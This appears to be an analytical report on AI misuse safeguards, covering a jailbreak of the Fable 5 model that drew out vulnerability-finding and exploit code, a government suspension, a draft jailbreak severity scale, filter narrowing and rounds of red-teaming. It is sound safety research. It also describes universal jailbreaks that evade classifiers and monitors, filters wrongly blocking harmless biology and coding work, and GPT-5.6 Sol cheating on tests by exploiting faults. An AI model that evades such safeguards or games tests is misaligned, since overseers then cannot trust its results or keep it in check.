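| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | 22 |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology filter | 59 |
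| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with a narrower cyber filter | 84 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2, which blocks less in both subjects | 153 |

### The bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether or not they were in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that this was the first time a government's action had caused a developer to withdraw a model from the public.

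Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. In its tests, several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic believes the technique only got answers to probably harmless requests inside the safety margin.

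This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Testing that would require using the technique to ask Fable 5 for things that weaker models cannot do and checking whether the classifiers still fired. Anthropic says that the technique gave access to only one kind of behaviour, but does not describe such a test. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had little reason to favour Anthropic, because it is part of the Department of Commerce, which had issued the order.

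### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it, which an attacker who knows about the repair would probably try first. In the Rapid Response benchmark, retrained filters were much worse at stopping altered versions of an attack than familiar ones.

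The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say by how much. Some increase is unsurprising, because a programmer fixing a bug might ask why a long input crashes a program, and so might someone looking for a flaw to exploit.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more and blocked basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably concerned the original release's filter, since Anthropic describes the new classifier as a cyber safeguard. Many users had little experience with the original filter because they had had access to the model for only three days before its return.

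Anthropic therefore accepted more false alarms to block something it considered almost harmless. Anthropic says it acted quickly even though the risk was low, while the article describes the new restrictions as part of an agreement with the government. If the article is right, the repair had to satisfy the government as well as strike the balance Anthropic wanted between preventing misuse and avoiding wrongful blocks.

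### How much of the suspension went on training

Customers waited 19 days for Fable 5 to return, but training the classifier probably took only a small part of that time. A full repair usually takes one to ten days, which would have left at least a week of the 18 days between the order and the end of the controls.

The return of Mythos 5 also suggests that the classifier was not the only cause of the delay. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Those organisations use the model without Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so their access cannot have depended on the new classifier. In his letter about Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned progress in negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments, neither of which has much to do with retraining.

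Training and review can't be timed separately, because Anthropic does not say when it started training the classifier, when the classifier was ready or how long CAISI tested it. It does say that it spent roughly the two weeks before the return reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government and other partners. Training and review may also have overlapped, since engineers could have begun generating training examples as soon as they had Amazon's prompts, and government testers may have found faults that required more training. Anthropic may even have known about the bypass before the order. The repair therefore took at most about three weeks, and could have taken only a few days.

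### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model, and they had no agreed standard for rating its severity. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed a standard that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the proposal was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

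The Anthropic draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Experts work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
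| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is possible soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain always starts at CJS-0, whatever its other scores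 would have been.

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak rates as CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave users nothing they could not get from weaker models, so it would score at or near zero for capability gain. That is convenient for a company whose model the government had just restricted, though it does not make the scale wrong. A more basic problem with the scale is that, three days after a release, it is hard to tell whether a new jailbreak scores low for breadth because it works on only one task or because nobody has tried it on others yet.

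Because the scale measures jailbreaks against existing tools, ratings can fall even as attackers become more capable. If several companies release strong models with weak filters, a jailbreak of any one model adds little to what attackers can already do, so its rating falls, although attackers are better off than before the releases. The scale is therefore useful for deciding which repair to do first, but much less useful for judging whether models in general are safe enough.

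Anthropic plans to base its response on a jailbreak's severity, but has published a specific commitment only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Once the company confirms that a jailbreak is this severe, it has committed to immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations. The commitment sets no time limit for confirmation or a full repair, and Anthropic has published no deadlines for the less severe classes.

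Fable 5's fallback could let Anthropic put a preliminary mitigation in place quickly. For example, the company could send nearly all cyber requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it trained a more precise classifier. To hear about jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promises to tell the government about significant jailbreaks quickly and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.

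### Letting ordinary biology questions through

Fable 5's biology filter diverted almost all biology requests, as Anthropic had intended. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced it with a narrower filter, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, set out the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm.

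Fable 5 could now answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Good and bad uses are harder to tell apart in these fields because they can involve the same work. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

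Anthropic says it did this work over "several weeks", and the new filter arrived 59 days after the release. Because of the suspension, customers could use Fable 5 for only about 40 of those days, which limited what Anthropic could learn from their requests. The company estimates that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The delay would have been about two months for school biology and medical questions, and longer for professional research, most of which the filter still blocked in November.

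Anthropic does not report how often either version of the filter missed harmful requests, so the 85% figure shows only that the new filter fires less often. A filter that let through 85% of biology requests at random would produce the same figure. The launch filter blocked nearly everything about biology, so it presumably missed very few undisguised harmful requests, and narrowing it can only have increased the number missed. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" fires on dangerous content, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. It reports no jailbreak testing of the new version.

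The increase may well be small. Most of the newly permitted questions have little to do with weapons, and at launch Anthropic kept its older biological weapons classifiers running alongside the broad filter. If it still does, a dangerous request has to get past both. But outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up for convenience without the missing rate.

The reported 85% reduction also changed meaning. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures can be right only if professional research accounted for very few of the original fallbacks. If it accounted for 10% and the new filter still diverts all of it, an 85% cut in the other 90% would reduce the total by only about 77%.

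### A narrower cyber filter or a better one

Anthropic made a similar claim about cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, saying that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Later in the same announcement, it said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct.

The company also says that part of the improvement came from a change in the rules, because Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities. When a developer permits something that it used to forbid, the number of blocks falls even if the classifier has not become any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. If v is the share of the old interventions that concerned requests now permitted, and c is the reduction in all other interventions, the total reduction is:

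v + (1 − v)·c

Anthropic does not publish v. The table shows what a total reduction of 60% would mean for different values.

| Share of old interventions that the new rules permit (invented) | Reduction in the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 0% |

In the last row, the classifier has not improved at all.

It is also unclear how many of the blocked searches for vulnerabilities were mistakes under the old rules. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic said it aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. It considered searches for easier ones mostly harmless, but the safety margin still caught a large fraction of them. Only these blocked searches for easier vulnerabilities were false positives. The September announcement permits searches for vulnerabilities without repeating this distinction. Fable 5.1 still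 diverts exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

The new rule also helps attackers, who can have Fable 5.1 find a flaw in published source code and then write the exploit themselves or with another model. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people look for flaws and report them responsibly. This argument is persuasive for software whose makers publish fixes quickly, but less so for old equipment that nobody updates.

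The 60% is relative to the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which presumably included the classifier added in July. That classifier had increased false alarms in ordinary coding, so part of the September improvement may only have reversed the effects of the July repair. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 says that the new safeguards produced fewer false positives than those at the June launch, but it doesn't give a number.

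Some evidence suggests that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the underlying model was better at hacking. With its safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. A wider margin normally produces more false positives, so a fall in false positives suggests that the classifier had become better at recognising harmless work, unless the new rules account for the whole fall.

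The system card also describes how Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers. Staff start with exchanges that break the cyber rules and vary them to resemble the jailbreaks that worry them most. Automated red teamers then attack the classifier, and Anthropic adds their attacks to successive rounds of training. The data emphasise long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these would let someone misuse it on a large scale.

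Two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, and the company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its draft scale, so testers may still have found jailbreaks at the next level down, "high".

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen the filters. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

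### Fewer blocks in November, and more vetted access

Anthropic loosened both filters again in Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% in cyber and 40% in biology. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cyber.

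Combined with the earlier figures, these suggest that cyber blocks fell to roughly 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of their level before September, and biology blocks to roughly 9% (0.15 × 0.6) of their level at launch. Both estimates are uncertain because the company measured different things in different products. Users may also have stopped asking Fable about subjects it had often refused to discuss, which would reduce blocks without any change to the filter.

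Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. As in August, a fall in blocks does not by itself show how many harmful requests get through.

Fable 5.2 still diverts requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic has expanded vetted access for people who do this work. By 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5 launched, it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it set up with the US government. By November, security teams could apply to use the advanced cyber abilities of Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

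Business customers can also avoid the filters by using Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the product could use Mythos 5, which gives these customers the stronger model's help without joining the cyber programme. Because the product has a narrow purpose, Anthropic does not have to judge from a conversation alone whether someone asking for vulnerabilities is a defender.

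## Whether safeguards must be prepared ahead: the arguments

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's 2023 policy both contain if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. People who work on safeguards disagree about how early that work has to start. A developer can prepare for a hazard before any model poses it, respond quickly once someone misuses a model, or build general tools early and define each hazard later.

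These views come partly from the same researchers. Alwin Peng, Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez helped write both the 2024 paper that proposed rapid response and the 2025 paper that proposed constitutional classifiers as adaptable tools.

### Preparing before the ability appears

OpenAI is preparing for biological abilities that its models don't yet have. Its GPT-5.6 report describes early work for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or make a biological threat without human help. Staff wrote four scenarios with comments from independent experts, and shared them with trusted outsiders to help develop six test tasks. When red teamers attempted the tasks, the existing safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts.

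The best argument for starting this early is that warnings of dangerous capabilities come late. OpenAI gave outside red teamers access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 June 2026 and concluded that the model was below Critical in cybersecurity. The model had found promising flaws in well-protected software but had not turned any into a complete working exploit. On 7 August, about nine weeks after the red teamers got access, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model was Critical. Anthropic took about as long to go from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5, even though it already had detectors for cyber misuse at the start.

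Warnings can also be unclear because different tests can give conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a virology troubleshooting test, above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, which is based on experts' scores. On a test about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, it scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%. A developer that waited for a model to exceed the threshold on every such test would still have been waiting about a year after OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology.

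The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives another reason to have safeguards ready at release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which misuse becomes cheap and widespread. During this delay, called an adaptation buffer, defenders can use the new abilities and governments can strengthen their rules. The delay may be short. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If a developer releases a model unprotected and takes six months to build a filter, attackers may no longer need that model by the time the filter is ready.

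Developers of open-weight models have little choice but to prepare safeguards ahead. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. Developers can still remove dangerous material from the training data, but they have to do this before training. AISI tested this on open protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, though further training by a user may undo it.

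The strongest reply is that a developer may prepare for the wrong hazard. OpenAI's 93.5% applies to tasks based on threats its staff and advisers imagined, and a real threat may look different. Preparation also goes out of date. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at AISI, Davies (2025) says attackers have devised more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress. A filter built a year early will face attacks that nobody had thought of when its makers tested it.

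Preparing safeguards ahead may often be worth the money even if most of the hazards never appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for one hazard costs a company $5 million and would save two months of delay, at $50 million a month. Preparation then pays for itself if the hazard has more than a 5% chance of appearing, so the company could prepare for twenty such hazards, see only one appear, and break even. This assumes the filters stay off until a model needs them. Filters that go live earlier will wrongly block some harmless users to guard against a danger that may never appear. The calculation also counts only money, when the scarcest resource may be the few experts who can say what is dangerous.

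It also assumes that a company without safeguards will wait until it has them. That assumption became weaker in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

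If a company has firmly pledged to wait until its safeguards are ready, being unprepared delays its product. If the company may go ahead anyway, the harm falls on the victims of misuse instead. Early preparation then matters more to the public but spares the company less delay. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview in April, after the change, but its policy did not require this, so outsiders could not have counted on it.

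### Responding once someone breaks through

Peng and colleagues start from the failure of attempts to build an unbreakable safeguard. They point to computer vision, where a decade of research and thousands of papers on making image classifiers withstand deliberate attacks have produced what one researcher they cite calls "limited progress". If language models turn out the same way, developers will need to be good at repairing safeguards however much they prepare. AISI's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested, which supports this argument so far.

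Peng and colleagues say that whether quick repair is enough depends on how soon the developer notices a jailbreak, how well the repair method works, and how misuse happens, which developers can do little to influence. Their benchmark assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. That is plausible for instructions to make a known poison, but much less so for a hazard that nobody has defined, because reviewers would not know what to look for.

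Blocking one jailbreak doesn't necessarily fix the underlying weakness either. AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each. According to OpenAI, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

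Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Without this help, each jailbreak would probably have taken longer to find. Even so, a developer that relies on fixing flaws as they are found must fix them faster than attackers find new ones, and these rounds give little reason to expect that in cyber.

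The fastest repairs also build on earlier work. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 within about three weeks of the government's order in June 2026, but it had already defined the hazard, built the training pipeline and set up a weaker model to take over blocked requests.

### Building the tools first and the definition later

Sharma and colleagues made flexibility one of three aims for their classifiers, alongside robustness and practical use. They suggest that rewriting the constitution could also address problems with a model's own behaviour, which are unrelated to weapons. Flexibility lets a developer build the data pipeline, classifier design and monitoring software once and reuse them for new hazards, without having to guess in advance what those hazards will be.

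OpenAI's monitor is a good test of this idea because the company uses the same two-tier design for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that, on difficult test cases, the whole system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cyber conversations. Its miss rate was therefore nearly four times as high in cyber (19.4% versus 5.2%). The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so the true gap could be smaller. But AISI has also repeatedly broken the cyber safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI got weaker protection for the newer hazard even though it could reuse the design quickly.

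The main objection to defining the hazard late is that this step often takes the longest. In the nuclear case, Anthropic already knew how to build classifiers, and government staff spent about a year testing models before joint work on safeguards began. If a company waits until a model is ready to define the hazard, it may be unable to use its tools until experts decide what to forbid.

In cybersecurity, a better definition may not be enough, because the conversation often doesn't show who is doing the work and with whose permission. Anthropic said it expected to block the use of Fable 5 for activities such as writing exploits until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusts.

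General preparation therefore has to include a way of checking users, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted security teams. A company can set up identity checks and application procedures, and have staff ready to review accounts, before it knows exactly which requests it will restrict. It can also find experts and agree terms with them in advance. Doing so might have shortened the nuclear project more than any improvement in software.

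One advantage of a late definition is that the company can base it on what models actually do and what customers ask. Even then, it may need changing. After twelve weeks, Anthropic dropped Fable 5's rule against looking for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Whether more people shorten the work

Anthropic's first bounty took two months, but the participants needed far less time than that to do the work. The estimate from Sharma and colleagues works out to about 26 hours for each active participant, or roughly three hours a week. Working eight hours a day, they could have finished in just over three days, or about five at the top of the estimated range.

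Recruitment took time before the two months began. Anthropic announced the bounty in August 2024 but planned to contact successful applicants only in the autumn. Fewer than half of the people it invited took an active part. A company can use money to shorten this step only by spending it early to keep a group of testers ready.

The search for a serious flaw is also hard to divide among several people, because an attacker learns from each failed attempt. The four successful attackers in the public demo needed 50 hours each on average, which would take about four months at three hours a week but could take less than two weeks full-time. More attackers help where luck matters, because one of them may start with the right idea.

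Finally, testing and repair have to alternate, because nobody can attack a repaired system until engineers have repaired it. A rough formula for the calendar time, in weeks, is:

T = R + k·(s/w + r)

Here R is the time spent on recruitment, k is the number of rounds, s is the hours one skilled person needs to find a serious flaw, w is the hours that person works each week, and r is the time each repair takes. The table uses invented values, with three rounds, 50 hours to find a flaw and one week per repair.

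| Arrangement | Recruitment | Hours worked per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time attackers, newly recruited | 4 weeks | 10 | 22 weeks |
| Full-time attackers, newly recruited | 4 weeks | 40 | about 11 weeks |
| Full-time attackers, already on hand | None | 40 | about 7 weeks |

The number of attackers does not appear in the formula. Doubling it would raise the total hours of red teaming, which companies tend to publish, but would not bring the release closer. Paying people to work full time and keeping them between projects would cut the total time by about two thirds. The formula overestimates the time needed where attackers can share what they learn, and underestimates it where a flaw forces the developer to redesign the safeguard.

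OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 came close to the last row. Starting on 3 June 2026, four outside organisations attacked the safeguards using both human experts and automated methods. OpenAI says it has worked with such testers over many launches, so they already knew its rules. OpenAI also let them read the monitor's reasoning. The testing and repairs still took more than a month.

Money seems to have a clearer effect on how strong a safeguard becomes than on how soon it is ready. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying their defences, but its data do not show how much sooner a company could have reached the same robustness by spending more. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, but nobody knows when the filter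 would have been ready without them.

### Whether one hazard's safeguard covers another

AISI measures a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table lists AISI's comparisons from 2025, which AISI published and Davies described.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for help with biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
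| The same model, attacked for other harmful content and for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, all attacked for help with biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second comparison matters most for a developer facing a new hazard. Attackers needed about thirty times as long to get help with biology as with other harms from the same model. Companies aim extra classifiers and training at chosen hazards, and those measures do little against others. AISI found gaps even within a single kind of misuse, where some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company with an excellent biology filter should therefore assume it has almost no protection against a hazard it has not yet worked on.

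A developer can't expect more capable models to make up for missing safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands a code or language that a separate monitor does not.

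The first comparison is weak evidence that a developer can make its safeguards forty times stronger in six months. AISI does not name the two systems or say whether one company made both, and six months is the time between releases, not the time spent on the safeguards. The testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later system, so the ten minutes mostly shows that the first developer had not blocked a known attack. Davies himself calls hours of attack time a rough measure.

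The unevenness persisted into mid-2026 with GPT-5.6. Its cyber safeguards repeatedly failed within hours, but testers had so much inside information that these times can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. That claim is based on the company's own account of its internal and external tests.

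### Whether AI can speed up the work

AI already does much of the routine work, since language models write the training data, disguise the examples and judge the answers. It can also look for flaws, as in OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The researchers tested their best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. OpenAI reports that with the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

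This lets a developer test each repair without waiting for people. But the zero applies only to that one jailbreak, and AISI's testers found others that the search had missed or that got past the repairs.

An AI system that could design and train the classifiers by itself would save more time. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a similar task, giving it five hours and one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a given benchmark. The model had to choose the training data and method itself. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than its predecessor, but it often relied on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably carry out a full training recipe. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the test.

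That last fault would be serious in work on safeguards. A classifier can do very well on a fixed set of stored attacks and still fail against people who invent new ones, as happened to Anthropic's chemical-weapons version within two weeks of its publication. An AI model doing this research, if rewarded for the score on stored attacks, would tend to produce this kind of classifier. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks, for example by exploiting faults in the test. Someone would have to check its work against fresh attacks, so the slow part of the process would remain.

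Faster training would not shorten the other delays much. Government experts would still have to agree on what is dangerous, and developers would still need ordinary customers' traffic to learn how often a filter interrupts harmless work. Developers may also have to spend some of the time they save on more rounds of testing, because attackers can automate too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
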